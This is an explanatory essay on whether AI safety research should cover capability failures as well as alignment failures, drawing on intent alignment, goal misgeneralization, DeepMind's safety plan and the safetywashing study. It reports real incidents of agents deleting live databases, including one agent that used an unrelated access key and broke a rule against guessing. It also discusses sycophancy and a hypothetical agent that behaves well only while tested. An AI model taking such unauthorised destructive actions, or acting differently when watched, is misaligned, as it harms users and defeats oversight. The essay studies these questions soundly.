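# Should AI Safety Research Cover Capability Failures?

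## What capability failures are and how they came to be set apart

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, but they disagree about which harms their field should cover. A system can cause harm by competently pursuing a goal nobody wanted, or by pursuing the right goal and making mistakes because it lacks knowledge or skill or is unreliable. Many safety researchers concentrate on unwanted goals and leave mistakes to the engineers who make AI products work. Others think the field should also cover mistakes, at least those of very powerful systems.

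### The server example

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. An engineer tells the agent to free space on a server that is nearly full, and the agent deletes a very large database. It was the live database, which held the company's current orders and customer records. There are at least three possible explanations for what happened.

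The server held several old copies of the database under similar names, and perhaps the agent mistook the live one for a copy. If it had known which database was live, it would have deleted something else. This would be a *capability failure*, a bad outcome that occurs because the system lacked the knowledge, skill or reliability to do what it was trying to do.

Alternatively, the agent may have known what it was deleting. Its training had rewarded it only for freeing disk space, and the live database was the largest thing on the disk. This is an *alignment failure*, a bad outcome that occurs because the system competently pursued something its developers or users did not want. More knowledge would not have prevented the deletion, because a better-informed agent with the same training would just have found the database sooner.

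Perhaps nobody can tell which explanation is right. The logs contain a delete command, a time and a confirmation that the disk now has room, all of which are consistent with both. The company has lost the same data either way, but the engineer who has to prevent a repeat does not know whether to give the agent a better map of the server or change what its training rewards.

Several incidents in 2026 came close to the example of the mistaken agent, and one matched it almost exactly. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news report whose title quotes the agent ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's post about Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic. The developer had connected the model directly to a website's live database and let it run commands on its own. The model used a tool that empties a scratch database and then rebuilds its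 tables, but gave the tool the address of the live database. The reset affected all 22 tables, including users and reviews, though the developer could recover most of the data. Antipov partly blames the set-up, which let the agent run destructive commands on live data without anyone's confirmation.

A month later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to clear away the junk files that AI agents leave behind. During a safety test of that script, the agent deleted Guillemot's data folder and a week of work, 700 GB in total. Anthropic's software had flagged the script as risky and switched the job to an older model, and the switch may have contributed to the accident.

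The case of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, is harder to classify. On 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent working in the firm's test environment ran into a problem with a login credential. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The hosting company later restored the data. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* quotes the agent's reply when the firm's founder, Jer Crane, demanded an explanation. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version, which sounds like a capability failure. But it also wrote that it had broken a rule against guessing and had taken a destructive step nobody asked for, and overriding a rule to get a task done looks less like an innocent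 mistake.

The agent's own confession probably can't settle the matter. Live Science points out that such systems produce text from patterns in their training data and in the conversation, and that earlier studies found agents appeasing their users. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) draw a parallel with patients whose brain hemispheres no longer communicate, in whom the left hemisphere confidently invents reasons for what the right one did. They conclude that people should also be sceptical of plausible explanations from an AI.

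None of these agents was a *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The essay *what is it to solve the alignment problem* describes the systems that worry safety researchers as long-range planners with "an extremely broad range of vastly superhuman capabilities". If such a system ran the server and cared only about free space, it might foresee the engineer's attempt to stop it and act first. If it meant well, it would presumably not confuse a database with a copy, but it might make errors that no human would think to look for.

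### What "alignment" means and what the field should work on

These definitions don't settle whether safety research should cover capability failures. If alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, then the mistaken agent is not an alignment problem. It falls outside AI safety only if AI safety is solely about alignment, and no definition of "alignment" can establish that. Whether the word should cover every way in which AI might turn out badly, or only bad motives, is a question about vocabulary, and settling it would not determine which problems safety researchers should prioritize.

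People have used the word "alignment" both broadly and narrowly. One broad definition covers the whole topic of how to develop advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes. Critics of the narrow usage trace this definition to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organisation. It includes any bad enough blunder, whatever the agent meant to do. The drawback is that it also includes nearly everything else, even work that simply makes AI better at predicting the world.

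Descriptions of the field do not keep to the narrow sense of "safety" either. Williams and Yampolskiy describe AI safety as concerned with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, yet they include reliability and error tolerance among its topics. The safety chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes capability failures from "goal-related failures" and covers both, starting with capability failures, where a system lacks the skill to do what people ask of it. The system may never have needed the skill in training, or the skill may fail in a new situation. In one of the chapter's examples, a medical assistant encounters an unknown disease and proposes an exploratory trial, which leaves the participants with lasting ill health.

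### From one list of accidents to two axes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Williams and Yampolskiy call a landmark of the field, covers "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of AI systems. It classifies accidents by where in the design process things went wrong, rather than by motive, and illustrates each kind with an imaginary cleaning robot.

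Sometimes the designer of a cleaning robot writes down the wrong objective. The robot then knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or switches off its vision so that it finds no mess. Sometimes the designer has a good objective but cannot practically check it often, so the robot must learn from scarce feedback that it may throw away a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone. Sometimes the objective is correct and the robot would behave well if its beliefs were perfect, but its training data or model is not good enough.

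Amodei and colleagues put two problems under this last heading. *Safe exploration* means trying things out without causing a disaster. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by pushing a wet mop into an electrical outlet. *Robustness to distributional shift* means handling situations unlike those in training. For example, a robot that has never seen an office pet may try to wash it with soap.

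These are effectively capability failures, and Amodei and colleagues counted them as safety problems. In unfamiliar situations, they worried less about the drop in performance than about the system's failure to detect it. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. An agent controlling a power grid might overload it because it is confident, wrongly, that some region is short of electricity. They therefore wanted systems in unfamiliar situations to perform well often and to detect when they are performing badly.

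Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, proposed a much narrower meaning for "alignment" in April 2018. He called an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared such an AI to a human assistant doing their best. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, and still count as aligned.

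In the standard example, A goes out to buy apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano calls A aligned because it is trying to do what H wants and is only mistaken about what that is. Philosophers would say the definition is *de dicto* (A aims at whatever H wants, under that description) and not *de re* (A aims at the particular thing H wants, here oranges). Telling A more about H's tastes would make it a better assistant but no more aligned. An aligned A would also consider whether to ask H about the fruit first, and it could get that decision wrong too.

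This standard is now called *intent alignment*. Under it, the server agent that mistook the live database for a copy was aligned, but the agent that knew the database was live and wanted the disk space was not.

Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what counts as a motive in an AI system. One cannot simply infer the motive from the training objective. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that this is what humans are after. Christiano had originally said that he drew the line where he did partly because the excluded problems were less urgent. The writer Wei Dai objected that the split quietly demoted problems that might be crucial. Christiano replied that it was bad to use a definition to rank research and that he should not have written the remark, though he still wanted a separate name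 for the problem of motive.

Rohin Shah, whom the interviewer Robert Wiblin introduces as head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, recast Christiano's proposal as a way to divide the task of building AI that does what people want. Under an older division, researchers first define the behaviour they want and then find a way to get a system to produce it. For the server, somebody would have to specify good maintenance in advance, including which files matter. Shah's alternative is to build a system that is trying to do what people want, and then to make it competent enough to succeed. The agent would then have to find out which files matter, and it could ask. Shah conceded that this *motivation-competence* split is informal and fits simple systems poorly, since it means little to say that a program for reading handwritten digits is "trying" to help. He also thought motivation was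 the urgent half.

The next year, *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) presented the split as two dimensions of robustness. The idea had come up in work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger on *mesa-optimisers*, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Training selects such a model for doing well on the objective its designers chose, so in familiar situations it should behave both competently and as they wish. In unfamiliar situations, it may stop behaving competently, or it may competently pursue a different objective that happened to match the designers' in training but no longer does.

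Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity: how much worse does the system do on new ground? Mikulik proposed to plot it on two axes. One is *capability robustness*, how well a system's competence holds up in situations unlike those it was trained on. The other is alignment, how well its objective still matches the intended one. For a server agent that moves to an unfamiliar machine, the four corners look like this:

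| | Intended objective holds | Intended objective fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities hold** | It finds the real junk and removes it. | It skilfully frees as much space as it can, live database included. |
| **Capabilities fail** | It looks for junk, misreads the new layout and deletes the live database. | It goes after free space at any price, but its commands fail or hit files at random. |

More robustness is always better on the single scale, but it may not be on two axes. If the agent's objective has already gone wrong, more competence moves the agent from the bottom right corner to the top right. For some systems, Mikulik would prefer total confusion to skilful pursuit of the wrong objective. He also acknowledges that nobody had an obvious way to measure either axis. One reader suggested inferring what reward a system appears to seek from its behaviour in new situations, then measuring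 how much training a fresh system needs to do equally well by that reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) soon provided a concrete example for the right-hand column of the table. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still play the game well, but it was not pursuing the coin.

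*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) then offered a test for telling the two kinds of failure apart. The goal has gone wrong if the model still has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, but its behaviour fits some other goal. If it lacks those capabilities, the failure is one of capability. The test depends heavily on what "capability" means, and the paper could give only a provisional definition. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the split a sensible abstraction, but adds that an agent's false belief about which targets it can reach can cause both kinds of failure at once. This is one source of doubt about whether the two kinds are distinct.

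## The case that capability failures are milder and will be fixed anyway

Suppose the company in the server example can afford one safety researcher. Many people in the field would advise that researcher to leave the mistaken agent to the company's engineers and work on the agent that wanted the disk space. Adam Jones of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, summarised this view. People often sort AI risks into malfunctions, misuse and misalignment. On this view, malfunctions "will largely resolve themselves as we get more competent AI systems", and many tools for handling them already exist. Companies should be careful about where they deploy AI while it still makes such mistakes, but outside a few specific contexts a mistake is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. Misalignment is harder, because people have worked on it for years and still aren't sure how to solve it.

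Jones was describing a common way of thinking, not defending it. He complained that the list leaves out problems that would remain even if alignment were solved, such as races between developers. The summary also lumps together four independent reasons: errors may be easy to correct, they may fade as systems improve, companies may already be paying to remove them, and they may call for skills that safety researchers don't have.

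### A mistaken system is not an adversary

An agent that has confused the live database with an old copy is still trying to do what the engineer wants. It has no reason to hide the error, and it stops if the engineer tells it to. The argument also assumes that ordinary testing and repair can deal with an error that no agent is trying to preserve.

A clean test result is better evidence against mistakes than against misalignment. If the engineers build a practice server full of similar file names, the mistaken agent will probably make its mistake there too, where it does no harm. But an agent that is seeking disk space and can recognise a test might leave the live database alone until the test is over.

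Mikulik similarly argued that competent pursuit of the wrong objective is more worrying than a breakdown of competence, because a capable enough agent might hinder people's attempts to shut it down. This is reassuring about an agent that stops acting competently in a new situation, but less so about one that issues flawless commands based on a single false belief, as the mistaken server agent did.

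Rohin Shah made a related point in 2018, when he recast Christiano's definition as a split between motivation and competence. If a powerful system optimises an objective that its designers wrote down, a small error in the objective can lead to a very bad outcome. If the system is instead trying to help, Shah expected its incompetence to cause only small problems. He thought such a system was much less likely to cause human extinction, though he acknowledged that it might by building an unaligned successor.

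Google DeepMind relies on the same argument in its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Shah led. The plan argues that standard safety engineering can drastically reduce the risk when there is no adversary, and that it should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones.

The gap in the argument is timing. The mistaken agent would have accepted correction, but the database was gone before anyone offered it. Accepting correction makes an agent's failures mild only if people survive the first error in good enough shape to correct the next. That is a safe assumption when the loss is customer records. Whether an honest error could ever be too large to recover from is a separate dispute.

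### Errors should fade as systems improve

Lawrence Chan, then an AI doctoral student at Berkeley, commented on Mikulik's note that one might expect that "capability failures will go away with scale" while alignment failures get worse. Scale means larger models, trained with more data and computing power.

The argument depends on scale fixing capability failures but not wrong objectives. A capability failure is by definition a lack of knowledge, skill or reliability, and scale tends to improve all three. Scale does not supply the right objective, so a stronger system with a wrong one pursues it more effectively. In the server example, a more capable version of the mistaken agent would check which database was receiving new orders and leave it alone, while a more capable version of the agent that wants disk space would also find and delete the backups.

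Chan's example of a clean capability failure is a robot that plans by searching through possible movements. In a new setting, the robot may score poorly even on the reward its designers specified, because a good plan is too hard for its search to find. Chan's supervisor, Anca Dragan, had told him that the planners in real self-driving cars also have this problem. Presumably a faster or better search would help, without any change to the robot's goal.

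Chan distinguished the two kinds of failure to help researchers judge how important a line of work is and how *neglected*, meaning how little effort goes into it compared with the size of the problem. A problem that shrinks by itself while the other grows should get less of their time.

It is fairly safe to say that any particular error will disappear once systems are good enough. It's much less safe to say that errors in general will, because people give better systems harder and more numerous jobs. Roughly, the harm to expect from mistakes is

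harm = N × p × d,

where N is the number of actions that AI systems take, p is the chance that an action goes wrong, and d is the average damage when it does. If p falls tenfold while N grows a hundredfold, the harm grows tenfold even with d unchanged. And d may not stay unchanged. Shah and colleagues, who expect better capabilities to reduce mistakes, also expect the potential harm from a mistake to increase significantly as AI systems act more in the real world. So the argument needs p to fall faster than N and d rise, and nothing in the definition of a capability failure guarantees that.

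### Companies already have reasons to fix errors

An AI company whose agents delete live databases will lose customers, or at least receive complaints, so it will know about the problem and have a financial reason to fix it. Suppose that, for this reason, a thousand engineers in the industry work on reliability and ten people work on detecting deception by AI systems. One more person would then add 0.1 per cent to the work on reliability or 10 per cent to the work on deception. Even if the two problems were equally serious, that person would probably do more good working on deception.

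This argument is about the value of additional work, so it depends on whether companies neglect mistakes, not on how much harm the mistakes do. Shah and colleagues make a version of it, citing the many existing efforts to make AI more capable as a reason to leave mistakes out of their plan.

Customers don't press companies equally hard to fix every fault. A model shows *sycophancy* when it tends to tell users what they want to hear, and one likely cause is that human raters gave higher marks to answers that agreed with them. Shah and colleagues class it as misalignment. The users who might complain about a flattering assistant are the ones it flatters, so a company may lose nothing by leaving the flattery in. In this respect, sycophancy seems very different from ordinary errors.

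But the same reasoning implies that the market will do less about some errors than others. Customers push companies to fix faults that are noticeable, frequent and harmful to them. They have less reason to push when a wrong answer looks right, when the damage falls on somebody else, or when the failure is so rare that no customer has met it yet. A company can sell an excellent product while doing very little about a mistake that happens once in ten million uses. The argument is therefore strongest for everyday errors and weaker for the ones that safety researchers are most likely to worry about.

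### Different problems call for different techniques

One could argue that if alignment and capability problems need different methods, people who are good at one have no special advantage at the other, so it makes sense for separate groups to handle them, just as hospitals have different people investigate fraud and reduce surgical errors. Christiano gave this as one reason for defining alignment narrowly, writing that the problems he left out were "likely to involve totally different techniques".

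The best support for this comes from how oversight works. To rule out misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose *informed oversight*, in which the overseer knows everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and correctly judges whether to endorse that output. If an AI's plan has a harmful side effect and the AI has represented that side effect internally, a good enough overseer can find it there. But suppose somebody asks an AI to design a new chemical compound, and it turns out to be destructive in a way that nobody, including the AI, foresaw. The overseer can read everything in the system and find nothing wrong, because only tests or better knowledge of chemistry would reveal the cause of the harm.

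Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, also sort threats by their source so that the remedy can fit the threat. They distinguish between harms caused by misdirected competence and harms caused by incompetence, and they would like separate conferences and reviewer pools for the different aims now called "alignment".

The argument runs into trouble if safety research is distinguished by its methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI, which shows what a system can do and improves its average performance, with alignment research, which has to show what nobody can make a system do and put a limit on its worst outcomes. For a safety claim, a benchmark score of 99.9 per cent is less informative than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed. This difference in method is real, but it doesn't separate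 bad motives from honest mistakes, because some of those failures will be honest mistakes. Ruling them out requires worst-case methods, and if mainstream AI doesn't develop them, that is a reason to include rare mistakes in safety research.

The tools also overlap. Shah and colleagues recommend making systems highly robust as one measure against mistakes, and they refer readers to the part of their plan on misalignment for the techniques.

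### How Google DeepMind treats mistakes

Shah and colleagues' April 2025 plan concerns *severe harm*, which means incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly qualifies, but a fatal crash of a self-driving car does not, because fatal crashes are already common with human drivers. Shah and colleagues leave society to decide about the cases in between.

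The plan groups risks by who, if anyone, intends harm, since that determines what defence will work. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI is. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Mistakes happen because the real world is complex.

More exactly, a mistake is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, where the AI did not know that the outputs would have harmful consequences its developer did not intend. In the plan's example, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, and the power fails. The sequence has to be short because people have time to counteract a harm that builds up over a long period, and the plan would class such a harm as structural.

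A lot depends on the word "know", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They ask whether the harm came from an *intrinsic reason*, a factor in the AI system or its training process, or an *extrinsic reason*, a factor in the outside world. For example, an AI might make a joke about death that would normally be funny, not knowing that the user is at a funeral. That reason is extrinsic, so the joke counts as a mistake. If a system rejects loan applications because part of it responds to the applicant's ethnicity, the reason is intrinsic, and the system counts as misaligned even if it is not plotting anything. The AI does not have to be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could detect it by training a *probe*, a small program that reads information from the model's internal activity.

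"Mistakes" in this sense are therefore a narrower category than capability failures. The server agent that deleted the live database while trying to help made a mistake if only a colleague knew which database was live. But if a probe could have found in the agent's internal activity that the database was live, and the agent failed to use that information, the deletion looks like misalignment by the plan's test, although most people would call it a lapse. So by setting mistakes aside, Google DeepMind has not set aside every failure of competence.

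Shah and colleagues do not treat mistakes as trivial. Their present-day example is an AI that took a sarcastic remark seriously and suggested adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Agents could cause more harm because they may lack context that a human would have. Medical staff often pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI that sees only the digital records may make a poor decision. When a system splits a task into nested subtasks, the part that works on a subtask may lack information about the overall purpose, and the part that assembles the results may lack information about how far to trust them. The plan compares this with the Challenger disaster, in which upper management did not take concerns from lower levels seriously enough.

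Yet they find it relatively implausible that a mistake by itself would cause severe harm. Safety practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Where people have to defend against attackers, the same defences should also stop a system that takes a harmful action by mistake. In fields such as industrial safety, where accidents are the main concern, engineers already have precautions that greatly reduce severe risks. They add that this all depends on people continuing to apply such precautions to AI.

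They also admit that the good record with human mistakes partly reflects how high the bar for severe harm is, so the argument offers little reassurance about mistakes that would ruin a company or black out a region. The argument also depends on AI operating under the same protections as people, though companies may well adopt AI partly to work faster than those protections allow.

The plan names two settings where severe harm from a mistake is most plausible. One is scientific research, where an AI may develop a harmful technology without realising it is harmful. For example, an AI might have created "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use, if scientists had not warned of the risks in advance. The other is military use, where the stakes are extreme and competition may push countries to deploy systems they don't fully trust. These are large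 exceptions, especially research, which is one of the main things people want advanced AI for.

For the mistakes that remain, Shah and colleagues list four mitigations:

- **Improve the AI's capabilities.** Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so this is a major part of the remedy.
- **Keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes.** The leaders of the United States and China, for example, have affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
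- **Use shields.** A separate system checks that each action is safe before the AI carries it out. An AI that cooled data centres worked under this kind of check.
- **Deploy in stages.** Developers test the system in many settings and raise the stakes only as they find and fix problems, as they have with self-driving cars.

Unlike improving capabilities, the other three items in this list limit what an AI can do or where it can do it, and they would also be useful against a misaligned system. AI companies already work on improving capabilities because that is what they sell, and a safety researcher may have reasons not to help.

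The plan is also written for AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to much stronger systems, but they leave "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work. They expect capabilities to grow without large jumps as developers add computing power and research effort, which would let researchers test the plan on successive systems and find its flawed assumptions. But they allow that progress could become so fast that people have very little time to react. They call severe harm from mistakes unlikely based on a comparison with human mistakes and human safety engineering, and they do not argue that this comparison still holds for systems far beyond human level.

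In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued against waiting on the general ground that thinking about later risks now helps people see which decisions would be good for the present but leave them unable to steer afterwards.

### Wei Dai's objection

In 2018, Wei Dai and Christiano discussed whether the split between motivation and competence should decide what is urgent. Dai was willing to use the split to break a large problem into smaller ones. But it classed two problems he considered crucial as matters of competence: helping people better understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. An AI that wants to do both but can't still counts as aligned. If people then hear that alignment is the urgent part, they will conclude that these problems can wait, even though nobody has argued that they can.

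Shah defended the ranking. He thought a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai replied that realising this is easy but helping is much harder. He also asked how the AI could tell which actions are high-impact before it knows what people value. Shah was less optimistic about manipulation, because defending against it probably takes great competence, which the AI can't take its time to acquire. But he considered that problem further away.

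Christiano conceded that a definition should not set priorities, and he withdrew his remarks about urgency and about different techniques. He also said it was not obvious that alignment had a higher priority than those problems or other aspects of safety. He wanted a separate word for alignment so that people who disagree about its importance could compare it with other problems.

The two then argued about priorities. Christiano had rated work on the corruption of human values as about ten times less cost-effective, and he explained that he meant the return on effort, not how much was at stake. He reasoned that research on the subject will achieve less if people care little about how their values change. Dai drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if people don't guard their values, the designers of AI will have more influence over them, so it is more important that the designers know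 what they are doing. This was a disagreement about facts, and neither persuaded the other.

Jha and colleagues, however, describe a common usage in which an AI is misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible, which makes every capability failure an alignment problem. They advise keeping questions of policy separate from questions of scientific scope.

### Which of the arguments can be checked

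The claim about scale is the easiest to test. Researchers can give successive models the same tasks to see whether the errors disappear, and check whether new errors appear on the harder tasks that people give newer models. To test the other half of the claim, that alignment failures grow worse, they also need a reliable way to distinguish alignment failures from capability failures.

Researchers can also check the commercial argument against facts about which errors companies fix, how quickly, and whether they put any effort into rare ones. These facts would narrow estimates of how much one more researcher would add, but would not settle the question.

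The claim that a mistaken system does not resist correction is nearly true by definition, so experiments are unlikely to overturn it. Researchers can check whether AI errors are mild by measuring how much damage they do before anyone steps in and how often ordinary precautions stop them. They can also partly test the argument from techniques by trying methods developed for misalignment on honest errors. If those methods help, safety researchers would have less reason to leave such errors to others.

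## The case that fixing capability failures hastens superintelligence

If companies will fix AI mistakes anyway, a safety researcher who helps them wastes some time. Some people in the field fear that helping them also does harm, because it hastens superintelligence, which no one yet knows how to align.

### From a reliable agent to an earlier superintelligence

Suppose the company that lost its database no longer lets AI agents touch live systems. A safety researcher then finds a training method that makes agents check which database is live before they delete anything, and it works. The argument continues as follows:

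1. The company lets agents back onto its servers, and so do other firms that had stayed away for the same reason.
2. The agent's developer earns more and attracts more investment, which it spends on chips, staff and larger models. Its own researchers also get more done with the better agent.
3. Superintelligence therefore arrives sooner than it would have.
4. People working on alignment have less time to finish.

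Few people would dispute the first step of this argument. Paul Christiano has called unreliability a major obstacle to many uses of AI. He concluded that any work that makes practical systems more robust also makes AI products more valuable.

Christiano partly agrees that faster progress makes AI safer, because more capable AI makes fewer mistakes. A smarter AI is less likely to start a war by misunderstanding the strategic situation, or to cause a nuclear accident. But he considers such errors mostly non-catastrophic and a small part of the danger. He worries more about systems that are trying to do harm. For those, it matters how safe they are when they reach a given level of capability, and reaching it a year earlier does not make them any safer.

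### Incompetence as protection

A more direct worry is that repairing an agent's failing commands makes it more dangerous if its aims are bad. As Mikulik's two axes showed, such an agent does less damage if it is bad at pursuing those aims. The researcher may not realize they have increased the danger, because a failed command looks much the same whatever the agent was trying to do.

AI companies already depend on this protection to some extent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the models the company had by mid-July. Its argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic,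 Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. So their conclusion is a best guess by informed outsiders. If they are right, the models' limited capabilities protected people more than safety work did.

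Some of those limits are ordinary capability failures. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the risk report covers, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that take several weeks. Any company would want to fix these faults, and doing so would make the model a better research assistant. If the model had bad aims, the same fixes would also make it more dangerous.

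Whether a fix is worth making then depends on how likely bad aims are. Let q be the chance that an agent has bad aims, M the extra harm it could do after the fix if it does, and H the harm from honest mistakes that the fix prevents if it doesn't. The fix reduces expected harm only if

(1 − q) × H > q × M.

If M is a thousand times H, a 1 per cent chance of bad aims makes the fix a bad idea, but if the worst that either agent can do is delete a database, the fix is clearly worthwhile. The argument is therefore strongest for very capable systems, whose alignment nobody can confirm, and weak for most agents that companies now use.

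The argument also compares a world with the fix to one where the error stays, but companies are removing these errors whether or not safety researchers help. A researcher who declines to help therefore preserves the protection only until someone else finds the fix. The protection could end with little warning. The risk report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

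### Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) turned the worry about hastening AI into a rule for choosing projects. They start by observing that intelligence can help or harm safety. A smarter model avoids failures more easily, but it can also more easily act destructively or help a malicious user.

A researcher can raise a model's score on a safety test either by improving safety alone or by making the model smarter in general. When research meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable in general, Hendrycks and Mazeika call that side effect a *capabilities externality*. By general capabilities they mean things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Greater intelligence has a mixed effect on safety, so the smarter model may leave the world no safer, even though its safety score went up.

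They therefore ask researchers to measure both effects and to improve what they loosely call the *safety-capabilities ratio*. The aim is *differential progress*, which means advancing safety faster relative to general capability than would otherwise happen. As a further precaution, they recommend that safety researchers avoid advancing general capabilities at all, because many other people already work on capabilities and there are enough neglected safety problems that don't require advancing them.

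In a 2023 online exchange with Christiano, Hendrycks said he thought the ratio was the right standard for judging results but a poor guide to decisions. Researchers are uncertain about the effects of their work, companies reward them for making models smarter, and their rivals are doing the same. Under these pressures, researchers can easily persuade themselves that a capability advance will later bring enough safety benefits to justify it. A rule to avoid measurable externalities altogether leaves less room for that kind of rationalization.

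Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the rule to several popular lines of safety work. Training a model to satisfy its users tends to make it smarter, because users prefer smarter models. Making a model more truthful partly means making it more accurate, so they would rather have safety researchers work on calibration and honesty. They are more favourable to *anomaly detection*, or noticing inputs unlike those in training. More accurate image classifiers also tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection with little effect on accuracy.

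Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer two objections. Some researchers say they must advance capabilities because certain safety problems appear only in more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that these researchers can let the rest of the field build such systems and study them afterwards. Others say a well-meaning organisation should race ahead of its competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead, and think the money spent on racing might reduce risk more if it went to safety research.

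The rule would permit some remedies for the server agent's failure and not others. Giving the agent a better general understanding of file systems would make it more capable at many tasks, so under the rule a safety researcher should leave that to the company. The rule would probably allow a detector that flags an unfamiliar server and stops the agent, because the detector adds nothing to what the agent can do. Hendrycks and Mazeika also count robustness in unusual situations as one of the four main areas of safety research. Their rule therefore excludes remedies that work by making a system smarter in general, but not all work on capability failures.

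But a detector like that would also help sell agents. Hendrycks, one of the best-known opponents of capabilities externalities, rejected this commercial version of the argument because making a product more valuable is different from making it more intelligent. He accepted that safe systems sell better and that this could bring the danger forward, but thought the effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Being too sensitive to it would count against even talking about the risks of AI, since that also attracts attention and investment.

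### What *Safetywashing* measured

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika joined a larger group that tested how closely safety scores follow general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores in a table B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.

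They then looked for the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. If PC₁ is the list of weights, then

capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the table. Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 4.58, and a much smaller Qwen model scored −7.56. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that neither tends to follow the other. They did the same with *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train each model.

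Two of the benchmarks were common tests of alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

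For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 per cent as low. By that standard, these two tests are hard to distinguish from tests of capability. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher alignment score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. To prevent it, they propose defining AI safety within machine learning as a set of research goals that measurement can separate from general capability. Many capability failures would then fall outside the field, because general progress reduces them.

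The study less clearly supports the claim about hastening superintelligence. It found that more capable models score higher on these tests. The argument depends on the reverse, that working to raise the scores makes models more capable, and a correlation across models cannot establish that. If anything, the finding supports the argument from neglectedness, because one more safety researcher adds little to a score that rises with scale anyway. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and users' preferences in chat are only a rough guide to how often an agent makes a serious mistake.

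### The dispute over human feedback

The most contested example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is rewarded for answers the second rates highly. Christiano helped develop the method as alignment research. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, where it made a language model much easier for the public to use.

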